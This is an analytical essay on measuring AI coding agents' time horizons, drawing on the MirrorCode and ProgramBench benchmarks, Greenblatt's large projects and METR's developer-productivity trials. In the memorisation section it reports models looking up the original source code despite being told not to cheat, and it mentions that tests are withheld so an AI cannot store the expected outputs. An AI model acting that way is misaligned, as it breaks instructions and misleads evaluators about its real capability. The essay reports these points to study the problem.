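Over the last 12 months, the horizon grows eightfold in team time and 128-fold in solo time, to more than two and a half person-years. Solo time grows faster mainly because long projects contain more work that people can do side by side, so anyone who looked only at solo time would greatly overestimate how much progress had sped up.

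Team time has its own problems as a unit. An estimator has to decide how large the team is, how well its members know each other and how much time they lose to coordination. For the converters, increasing the team from 10 people to 40 more than halves the team time. Nobody would run experiments with teams just to label a benchmark, so team times would be estimates too.

### What the pieces teach each other

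Steve Newman, a co-creator of the program that became Google Docs, thinks the bundling argument leaves out what people learn along the way. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, he writes that while finishing part of a large project, he may also learn something about the existing system, find a better way to test it, or notice a small difficulty that, together with twenty others, later makes him rethink the whole approach. An agent that loses its memory after doing one part passes on the code without what it learned.

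He compares two projects of his own. The first version of Google Docs, called Writely, took three people about four months in 2005, or about one person-year. Some of the work was hard, such as keeping a document consistent while several people edited it, but the three could hold the entire system in their heads, fix some problems as they arose and put off the rest. Scalyr, a company he founded in 2011, spent about 100 person-years over a decade building software that analyses the logs of large web applications.

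Newman says that his 2005 self could never have managed Scalyr, and argues that the habits that worked for Writely would often have got in the way. Scalyr's system ran across thousands of servers, and fixing its faults one at a time would have been hopeless, so engineers had to look through a month's problems and find a single change that would prevent a whole category of them. When the largest customer left, the company spent months deciding on a new direction and then years rebuilding the system around it. To trace slow queries, the team had to work out which few measurements to record, because recording everything would have produced too much data to manage.

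Two projects can't establish a general rule, especially when they differ in so much besides size. Scalyr had customers and competitors for ten years, and some of what Newman describes is the difficulty of running a company. His account does show why a project's parts can be hard to specify in advance, since nobody could have written a ticket in the first year for the strategic change that came in the middle.

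A commenter on the essay who researches language models raises a different objection. In his experience, the average project in that field lasts three or four months, and even major projects rarely take more than nine months and are easy to split into smaller parts. He therefore thinks AI research in industry laboratories may be easier to automate than software engineering as a whole. If he is right, Newman's argument matters less for AI research than for a system like Scalyr.

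Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone can check the parts. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of writing each of the 40 file converters correctly. If a test reveals every failure and the AI can keep trying, it needs 50 attempts on average and finishes the project. If no test exists, the chance that all 40 are correct at the first attempt is

$$0.8^{40} \approx 0.00013$$

or about 1 in 7,500. Dividing a project among agents therefore works best when its pieces are easy to check. For the rest, Cotra's manager AIs would have to recognise poor work without a test, which requires the kind of judgment that METR's graders found lacking in evaluation design.

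### Comparing the predictions with the results

If the strong form of Cotra's argument is right, the curve of AI success against solo time should flatten for projects that someone can break into pieces the AI can complete. Under Cunningham's proposal, an AI should do better on the file converters than on the database fault, even though both take one person 1,000 hours. Newman expects success to keep falling as projects grow, because larger projects need skills that smaller ones don't teach.

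Newman says that AIs will not have automated software engineering until they can handle projects of 100 person-years. Going from 80 hours to 100 person-years of 2,000 hours each takes more than 11 doublings, or about three years and nine months at four months per doubling. If the extreme bundling argument were correct, almost all of that further progress would be unnecessary.

METR's overall trend doesn't settle whether Cunningham's proposal is right. A doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly shorter than four, as the proposal would predict, but the difference is small, far less than the acceleration in the invented table. A modest tendency to overestimate the length of the longest tasks could also produce it. Even a perfectly steady trend would be weak evidence against the proposal, because METR tries to exclude tasks that are easy to divide, and on the remaining tasks solo time and team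 time should stay closer together than they do in ordinary software projects.

The results on judgment fit Newman's view that AIs lack important skills that coding benchmarks don't test. They bear less on his claim that larger projects need more of these skills, because scoring a philosophical argument is presumably a short task, and models still do it worse than people. Agents also struggle with real work at AI companies on tasks much shorter than a project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, stresses that such figures fall far below what benchmarks suggest. Most tasks that short can't usefully be divided among a team, so the gap probably has more to do with messy work than with long projects.

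A better test would give a team of agents two tasks that take one person the same time but differ in how easily people can divide them, without telling the agents how to split the work. Cunningham's proposal would gain support if the agents did much better on the divisible task. If they failed at both because they kept losing track of what they had learned, that would support Newman.

The compiler that Claude wrote in February 2026 comes fairly close to half of this test. Cotra cites a C compiler as one of the precisely specified projects that agents have completed and that would take people weeks or months. The 16 agents could divide a list of failing tests among themselves, but Carlini had to work out how to split up the work on the Linux kernel.

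## Rebuilding whole programs: MirrorCode, Bun and Greenblatt's projects

Long software jobs suit an AI best when it can check its own work. Rebuilding an existing program is close to ideal, because the original shows the correct output for any input. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI launched *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR in which models must rebuild 25 programs without seeing the source code. The programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, compression tools and bioinformatics software.

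The AI can run the original program with any arguments and read what it prints. It also gets the documentation and a set of example tests, but no internet access or outside libraries. To pass, the new program must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages, in every one of several hundred to several thousand tests. Epoch AI withholds 34% of the tests on average, because an AI that could see them all might store the expected outputs in a table. The original program is absent during scoring, so a solution that calls it fails.

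These rules settle the deliverable, the required quality and the reusable code, which many person-time figures leave open.

### Gotree in 14 hours

Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a tool for working with phylogenetic trees, which show how species are related. It has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251.

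The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a rarely used command for changing date annotations. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so gotree counts as unsolved, but Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, which seems fair.

The 2 to 17 weeks is a judgement rather than a recorded time, and recording one would take a lot of work. Collecting even an incomplete set of human times for METR's older and much shorter tasks took several researcher-years, according to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique of METR's time horizons. The range extends about a factor of 3 either side of six weeks. METR found that 80% of its own estimates were within a factor of 4 of the measured time. If the gotree estimate is no better than those, and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true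 time has roughly a one-in-three chance of lying outside the range.

At launch, the solve rates were 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model tested could reliably rebuild the small programs, and none could rebuild any of the largest. Models that failed usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

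These scores predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For its leaderboard of newer models, Epoch AI drops the small programs and tests the other 15 in two languages each, usually Go and Ada, so those scores aren't directly comparable with the ones in the benchmark's paper. Epoch AI also stops each attempt after seven days, whereas one run on a large program in the original tests lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

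### Ten to eighty times less than COCOMO

Basic COCOMO's formula for organic projects, which Wheeler used to price Linux, gives a far larger figure for a program of gotree's size:

$$2.4 \times 16^{1.05} \approx 44\text{ person-months}$$

COCOMO's estimate is about 6,700 hours, at 152 hours a month. Epoch AI's range is 80 to 680 hours, assuming a 40-hour week, so COCOMO's estimate is 10 to 84 times as high.

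One possible reason is the age of the formula's coefficients, which Boehm published in 1981. The table compares the rate of work each figure implies with the rates in QSM's records of completed projects.

| Basis | Hours for 16,000 lines | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Basic COCOMO, organic | 6,700 | 2.4 |
| QSM projects from 2010 | 5,700 | 2.8 |
| QSM projects in the 1990s | 3,500 | 4.6 |
| Epoch AI's upper estimate, 17 weeks | 680 | 24 |
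| Epoch AI's lower estimate, 2 weeks | 80 | 200 |

Even in QSM's fastest decade, projects were less than twice as fast as COCOMO estimates. The 2000 version of COCOMO II doesn't close the gap either, since it gives 62 person-months for an average project of 16,000 logical lines. Old coefficients therefore seem to explain a factor of two at most, and the rest of the gap has to come from differences in the job.

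A rebuild leaves out much of the work in an original project. The first developers have to decide what each command should do, write the manual and, on a team, coordinate with each other. They often write features that they later remove. An engineer rebuilding gotree alone starts with the manual and a working copy of the program. She still has to find out how the program behaves in cases the manual doesn't cover. Yang, Lieret and colleagues, who built a similar benchmark discussed below, compare this to a developer asking a product manager what should happen. But the engineer gets each answer in a fraction of a second, and the answers never change.

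These savings are large, but they probably can't explain the whole gap. The omitted work would have to account for 90% of the labour in an ordinary project to reduce 6,700 hours to 680, and 99% to reduce them to 80. The lower estimate also implies that the engineer finishes and tests a line every 18 seconds for two weeks. That is hard to believe unless her version is much shorter than the original, so the upper part of Epoch AI's range looks easier to defend.

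The gap is at least as wide for bigger programs. One MirrorCode target is Pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. COCOMO's organic formula gives 15 person-years for a program of that size. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates weeks to months for even the hardest programs in the benchmark.

### Porting half a million lines

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was a different kind of job because the source code was available. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, says AI translated 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days.

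COCOMO's organic formula gives 147 person-years for writing that many lines from scratch. A port keeps most of the design, so COCOMO II's rule for adapted code is a better fit. If the design stays the same, all the code is rewritten and integration takes as much work as for new software, the rule counts each line as 0.6 of a new one. With the line count reduced in this way, the organic formula gives 86 person-years. The largely automatic COBOL conversion of 1991 took 23% of the effort that COCOMO predicted. At that ratio, Bun would take 23% of the 147 person-years, or 34.

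These three figures differ by a factor of more than four, and none is a good estimate of what a human team would need. Translating between two modern languages can be repetitive, and people doing it by hand would soon write scripts for the common patterns. They would still have to work through the places where the languages manage memory differently, and the line count doesn't show how many there are.

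The 11 days are also calendar time, so they don't measure how many hours people worked. Reading 535,496 lines at one line a second would take 149 hours, and 11 eight-hour days contain only 88. One person couldn't have read all the code in that time, let alone checked it, so confidence in a port done this fast has to come largely from tests.

### Why ProgramBench's best score was zero

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets almost the same task as MirrorCode for 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the FFmpeg video software. None of the nine models tested fully rebuilt any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. About a month later, the same model had a solve rate of 56% on MirrorCode.

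Program size doesn't explain the difference. The median program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, and the smallest has 212. Both benchmarks also require a solution to pass every test.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Source code or internet | No | No |
| Tests the AI can use while working | About two-thirds | None |
| Limit per attempt | 7 days and 10 billion tokens (leaderboard) | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
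| Claude Opus 4.7's spending | $251 on gotree | $3.81 on an average program |
| Claude Opus 4.7's full solutions | 56% | 0% |

The most important difference is probably the visible tests. On MirrorCode, the AI can call a tool that runs its program against them and reports the result, then fix whatever failed. This matters because passing every test is hard. The median ProgramBench program has 770 tests. If an AI's solution had a 99.5% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, it would have a 2% chance of passing them all. Seeing which tests fail lets a worker fix the last few faults without having to guess where they are.

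An AI on ProgramBench could write its own tests, because it too can run the original program. Yang and colleagues point out that it could discover any behaviour the hidden tests require by running the same command. The models did too little of this. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls per program and GPT 5.4 averaged 16, both well short of the 1,000-step limit, so a larger budget alone might have changed little.

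A better set-up can keep a model working. *ProgramGym* (2026), a later project, tested a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, with an agent program that makes it revise its work in a structured way. *ProgramGym* reports that the model passed 56% of ProgramBench tests with this program, up from 35% with the general-purpose agent Claude Code. The much larger Claude Opus 4.7 passed a smaller share in the minimal set-up that Yang and colleagues used. A version of Qwen with extra training passed 43% after one round of work, 54% after three and 56% after five. These are shares of tests, not complete programs, and Yang and colleagues caution that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

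The zero result on ProgramBench is therefore weak evidence that AIs can't rebuild programs of this size. It mainly shows how models perform without ready-made tests when they have to decide for themselves when to stop. A person would also need longer under those conditions, so the 2 to 17 weeks for gotree don't apply to a ProgramBench task with the same number of lines.

### Greenblatt's person-year projects

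Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried much larger jobs in early 2026. He describes them in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). Two were software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He doesn't name them, but a program could easily check the results of both.

He wrote a *scaffold*, a program that starts the agents, divides work among them and keeps them going. He also spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build on. He could reuse much of this guidance for other tasks. After that the agents worked mostly on their own, though he had to remind them of their priorities, prompt them to continue and tell them to clean up their code.

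Greenblatt judged that the AIs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. In one, their version seemed to beat a large closed-source product in some respects, or come close, but it was worse in others, had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, he expected the result to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent.

A time horizon depends on finished tasks, and neither project was finished, so making 3 to 12 months of progress isn't the same as completing a task of that length. The reported progress could be anywhere from about 1% of the whole (3 months out of 30 years) to a third (12 months out of 3 years). Even a third of the work may be the easiest third. The missing features could also require a different design, in which case part of the completed work would be wasted.

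Counting passed tests is no better a way to measure completed effort. MirrorCode's failed attempts typically pass at least 90% of the tests, but nobody knows whether the remaining faults would take an engineer an afternoon or a month to fix. The fault behind Gotree's one failed test would probably take closer to an afternoon. In a large program, several dozen failures might share one cause deep in the design.

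Greenblatt also tentatively puts the 50% horizon of public models on 1 March 2026 at between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He estimates this is around 20 times the horizon on METR's task suite, and thinks well over 100 times is plausible. He had expected a factor of about 4. For tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, he thinks the horizon is only a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

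The next table applies his factors to the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Kind of task | Factor | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Random internal tasks at AI companies | 1/3 to 1/2 | 4 to 6 hours |
| METR's task suite | 1 | 12 hours |
| Easily checked software tasks | 20 | 240 hours, about 6 working weeks |
| The same, if the factor is 100 | 100 | 1,200 hours, about 7 work-months |

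So the claims that a model "can do six weeks of work" and that it "can do half a day" could both be true of the same model in the same month.

MirrorCode provides a rough check on the factor of 20. Gotree seems to lie near the limit of what the best models could do in mid-2026, since they reliably rebuilt smaller programs but never the largest. Dividing its 80 to 680 hours by 12 gives a factor of 7 to 57. This range is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate, but it comes from comparing one program with the horizon of a slightly older model. The check also isn't fully independent, because Greenblatt mentions forthcoming results from METR and Epoch AI among his reasons for changing his mind.

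### How checking lengthens the horizon

Greenblatt attributes the gap to an AI's ability to write a set of tests and then spend a very long time improving its program against them. The AI may get confused or make bad choices, but the tests expose most of its mistakes before they do lasting damage.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 1% of the steps of a job, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. Its chance of completing *n* steps is

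$$0.99^{\,n}$$

which falls to 50% at 69 steps. Now suppose tests expose 95% of the errors and the AI fixes them. The rate of uncorrected errors drops to 0.05%, and the 50% point moves to 1,386 steps, which is 20 times as far. If the tests catch 99% of errors, it moves 100 times as far. The AI is no better at any single step in these cases.

Easy checking thus helps while the AI is working as well as in training. Greenblatt separates tasks the AI can check itself from those only the company can check during training, for instance because it holds the right answers. He thinks performance drops more between these two groups than between the second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, the AI's ability to test its own work as it goes matters more than the company's ability to score that work during training.

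The advantage shrinks when a job requires new ideas. Greenblatt also gave his agents an AI research task in which they had to improve something that experts had already heavily optimised. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They could measure the effect of every change, but they were poor at finding promising ideas and deciding how long to spend on each. He thinks distributed systems and algorithm-heavy software are also harder to build through small improvements.

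His figures are for a 50% success rate, and he thinks the horizon at 90% is much shorter. As with METR's horizons, success varies widely between tasks of the same length, so a manager can't assume the AI will finish a particular program just because it would take a person six weeks.

The programs in MirrorCode may be unusually well suited to AI, even among rebuilding jobs. A reader of Epoch AI's launch note objects that they are mostly collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, so an AI can build them one small piece at a time. This is a version of the dispute over whether long projects are bundles of short tasks. In the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR staff member concedes that MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of the tasks in METR's existing suite, and that models seem to have partly mastered it before it was finished.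 The gotree result still stands, but both points are reasons not to read it as a six-week horizon for software work in general.

### How much the AI may spend

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge by the number of tokens their models process. MirrorCode's leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that typical published budgets run from 1 million to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and from 473,000 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, two widely used coding benchmarks. The leaderboard's limit is 625 times the highest of these.

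Tasks that would take people longer should presumably get larger budgets, but it isn't obvious how much larger. Greenblatt's horizon estimate assumes an equal-cost rule, which lets the AI spend about as much on tokens and experiments combined as it would cost to have a human do the same work. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, a figure chosen for convenience, rebuilding gotree by hand would cost $8,000 to $68,000. Claude Opus 4.7 used between 0.4% and 3% of that. The $2,600 run cost as much as 26 hours of the engineer's time.

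Under this rule, most benchmarks give the AI far too small a budget. Epoch AI notes that many of them limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even when the work would take a person weeks. An AI that fails under such a limit might have succeeded with a budget an employer would gladly provide.

The *Timelines Forecast* from AI 2027, a project that forecasts the development of advanced AI, similarly counts an AI's success only if the AI is at least as fast and as cheap as a human. This ceiling wouldn't have changed METR's early results, because METR spent less on its AI runs than the equivalent human labour would have cost.

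The rule is practical because an employer choosing between a person and an AI cares about cost, but it makes the horizon depend on prices. If token prices halved, an AI could make twice as many attempts for the same money, and its equal-cost horizon might rise even though the model hadn't changed. Costs have also moved in both directions between models. The Decoder reports that on MirrorCode's tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

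Errors in the human estimate also carry over to the budget. For a project estimated at 3 to 30 person-years, at $200,000 a year, the rule allows a budget of $600,000 to $6 million. A horizon that uses the rule therefore needs a stated wage, a date for the token prices and a base year for the human's tools.

### What the models may have remembered

MirrorCode and ProgramBench use open-source programs, which models have probably seen in training. As with Claude's C compiler, an AI that remembers the original has an advantage over an engineer who reads only the manual.

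Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised the code. The models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation doesn't dominate the results, though it can't rule out a contribution. The successes are fairly convincing evidence for this. The failures are weaker evidence, because the most famous programs, which models are most likely to remember, also tend to be large and difficult, so a model could benefit a great deal from memory and still fail.

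Yang and colleagues also tried forbidding models from using the original program's language. If models were mainly reciting code, this should have hurt all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others barely changed. Part of the reason may be that the share of solutions in Python rose from 36% to 51%, and the models may write better programs in Python than in the languages they would otherwise have picked.

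Rewriting a program in a different language prevents a model from copying the original verbatim, but the model may still recall its design and edge cases. The fairest human comparison for gotree might therefore be a bioinformatics programmer who had once read its source code, and who would probably finish in closer to 2 weeks than 17.

Some of Greenblatt's evidence avoids the problem. He says that a number of the large tasks he has seen AIs complete had no solution on the internet that the AIs could have remembered. He doesn't name his own projects, so outsiders can't check whether this is true of them.

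Direct copying is easier to prevent than recall, but preventing it requires cutting off internet access. When Yang and colleagues allowed access but told models not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of runs for three of the four models tested, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on about half of these models' tasks, so the true rate is uncertain.

### Code that nobody has to maintain

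The tests in MirrorCode and ProgramBench check only what a program does, so a solution can pass with duplicated functions, meaningless variable names and all its code in one file. Yang and colleagues found that models tend to put everything in a single file and write longer functions than people do. Greenblatt says the code from his projects is low-quality, although he has since found methods that he thinks would have made most of it acceptable.

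This matters for the human estimate, because an engineer could also work faster if nobody had to read her code. Suppose she needs 10 weeks to rebuild gotree so that colleagues can maintain it, and 6 weeks for a version that only has to pass the tests. The AI's version should then count as 6 weeks of work. If its owner later wants to add features, someone will have to do the other 4 weeks of work, and probably more, since tidying unfamiliar code takes longer than writing it tidily from the start.

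Recent models do considerably worse when software maintainers set the standard. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests changes to existing open-source projects against criteria for whether a maintainer would accept them, including correctness, design and thoroughness. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a coding agent and ranks its own model, SWE-2, but SWE-2 scored only 23.9%.

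SWE-2 scored 50.0% on the previous version of the benchmark, less than five points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The gap grew to almost 22 points on the new version, which has stricter criteria and larger tasks, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. Models that look nearly equal on smaller changes can evidently differ a great deal on larger ones, but Cognition changed the task size and the criteria together, so the scores can't show which mattered more.

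## Estimating how long developers would have taken without AI

A developer's time savings factor is the time a job would have taken her without AI divided by the time it took with AI. Once she has done the job with AI, the time without it can only be estimated. Controlled experiments used to provide a reference point because developers agreed to do some of their everyday work without AI, but by early 2026 many were no longer willing to.

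### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 developers, run between February and June 2025. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

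Each task was done only once, with AI either allowed or not, so the trial can't show how long a particular task would have taken under the other condition. It compares average times for 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average, and those with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

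Almost everyone had expected the opposite. The table applies the average predictions to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. The slowdown was measured from their own records of the time they spent on each task. They were badly wrong only about the effect of AI. A developer who spends 119 minutes on a task and believes that AI saved her 20% will conclude that it would have taken 149 minutes by hand. The true figure is 100, so her estimate is about 50% too high. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that Nate Rush,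 one of the researchers, said the trial did not fully explain this gap.

Counting lines of code would also have wrongly shown a productivity gain. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work. They also took longer, so the increase per hour actually worked was roughly 24%.

Becker and colleagues give several reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The researchers caution that the result could be very different for new projects and unfamiliar code. They cite an earlier experiment in which developers with AI wrote a simple web server 56% faster.

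The models in the trial are now old, so the 19% is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The gap between belief and measurement still matters because most later estimates of unassisted time depend on somebody's belief.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect, and METR considers both results unreliable.

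The main problem was that developers avoided the half of the trial without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Holding back tasks from a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 75% on the other four. Across all ten, AI cuts her time by 36%, from 20 hours to 12.8. If she submits only the six tasks with the smaller saving, the measured saving is 10%.

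Some developers also submitted tasks but didn't finish them when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of his no-AI tasks. If people mostly abandon the hard tasks, the remaining ones make unassisted work look faster than it is. Timekeeping also became harder because developers using agents often worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks the trial probably understates the speed-up, though it can't say by how much.

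METR considered several new designs. One would assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but this design would probably drive away even more of those who rely on AI. METR could also pay more for a short, intensive experiment, or give everyone the same task.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the last idea. All participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training a language model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot compares two models, so it can't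 show how long the work would have taken without AI.

### Asking a language model instead

Companies have plenty of data on AI use, but much of it doesn't show how long a person would have needed to do the work. For example, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 "agent-workdays", a measure of AI running time, for every day a human researcher worked in mid-August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

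In February 2026 Amy Deng, a researcher at METR, tried having a language model estimate from records of finished work how long the work would have taken without AI. Researchers call a model used this way a *judge*. She collected 5,305 transcripts of sessions that seven of METR's technical staff ran in January with the coding agent Claude Code. GPT-4o shortened each transcript but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the codebase would need to produce the same successful output.

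Deng told the judge to count only what the person ended up with. Failed or abandoned work counted as zero, as did time spent setting up agents. If the agent introduced a trivial bug and then fixed it, the judge was to ignore the fix, since a competent engineer wouldn't have made the mistake.

Deng estimated the time people actually spent by adding up the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. A period counted once even if the person was running several agents. If a developer types messages at 9:02, 9:08 and 9:31, they fall in two periods, which count as 20 minutes. If the judge estimates that the output would have taken two hours without AI, her time savings factor is 6. But if she spent the time between messages reading the agent's code, she worked for about half an hour and the factor is about 4. The method can also overstate the time spent, because a single short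 message counts as ten minutes.

The seven people's time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may well explain part of the difference, but with only seven people, Deng can't separate its effect from that of differences in their work.

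### How good is the judge?

Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from only the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. On average, the judge's estimates were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human ones, though some were further off. With an error of a factor of 3, a time savings factor of 6 could be anything from 2 to 18. Deng considers the method good enough to tell a time savings factor of 1 from one of 10 or 100.

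The correlation between the judge and the people was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, so by that measure the judge ranked tasks well. But a correlation can't detect an error of scale, because it would stay the same if the judge doubled every estimate.

The human figures were also estimates, since nobody had done the work by hand. Developers in the 2025 trial believed AI had cut their completion time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. If METR's staff made a similar mistake in 2026, a judge that matched their estimates perfectly would still overestimate the unassisted times. The staff knew about the earlier result and may have lowered their estimates to compensate, but the 34 comparisons can't show whether they did or by how much.

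The judge mostly gave longer times than the people did. Deng suggests several reasons:

- It tends to assume that a task succeeded if the user left without complaining.
- It reads each transcript separately, so it can count the same work twice when a user starts again in a new session.
- It imagines a generic experienced engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish sooner.

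Deng also asked several colleagues at the end of the day how much faster Claude Code had made them. All their answers were lower than the speedups that the judge's estimates implied.

Even a correct factor applies only to the hours spent with the agent. In Deng's example, a researcher codes with Claude Code for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends four more in meetings. Without AI, the whole day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, a factor of 2.5.

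### Days of more than 24 hours

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Developers there submit each change as a *pull request*, which others can review before someone merges it into the program. Epoch AI estimated how long 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 would have taken without AI. It then added up the estimates for each working day of each of 41 core contributors.

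| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more | Number of days at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% | 2 |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 3 |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% | 6 |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 47 |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% | 69 |

In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of days contained work that would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% represents only two days, when the repository had just launched. The rise between late 2025 and early 2026 is more convincing because it is based on much more data.

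A day with 24 estimated hours of work isn't proof that AI did much of it, because some of the work may have been done on other days. Epoch AI dates work by when developers saved their changes and divides a pull request's hours evenly among those days. If someone worked on a change all week and saved it only on Friday, all the hours would be assigned to Friday. The estimates could also be too high.

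Epoch AI had three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimate how long each pull request would have taken without AI, and used the middle estimate. The three sets of estimates ranked the pull requests very similarly, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

Differences between judges can change whether a day reaches the 24-hour threshold. If the three judges put a change at 4, 6 and 10 hours, a day with four such changes contains 16, 24 or 40 hours of work, depending on the judge, and the middle estimate just reaches the threshold. If unassisted work really takes twice as long as the middle estimates, every day the table lists at 12 hours or more belongs in the 24-hour group, and that group's share in the last quarter is 25% instead of 8%.

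Epoch AI also gave the judges more time to reason about a sample of 20 pull requests, which changed the median estimate by about 10%. Letting them read the complete change made almost no further difference. The estimates are therefore fairly stable, but they could still be consistently wrong. Epoch AI points out that Deng's checks don't apply to its own figures, because its judges saw code changes and descriptions instead of full transcripts.

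A change in how people write code can produce a rising trend, though a fixed error in scale can't. Epoch AI asked how long an engineer would need to produce the exact change that was merged, so needless lines raise the estimate, as they do in COCOMO. If AI-written code became more common and was longer than necessary, the trend would rise even if developers delivered the same features.

The wording of the question also matters. *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human task times from the performance of AI models. Its prompt for one set of estimates tells the model to lean slightly towards higher numbers when unsure. Epoch AI's prompt has no such instruction. Epoch AI also asked its judges to assume that the engineer already knew the codebase, whereas METR's baseliners were new to theirs. An hour in the Codex study can therefore correspond to several hours on METR's task suite.

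### Work that wasn't worth doing by hand

Suppose a developer uses AI to build a small tool that displays her test results. It takes her one hour and would have taken ten without AI, so the time savings factor is 10. She did not save nine hours, though, because she would never have spent ten hours on the tool. It is worth two hours to her, meaning that two hours is the most she would have given up for it.

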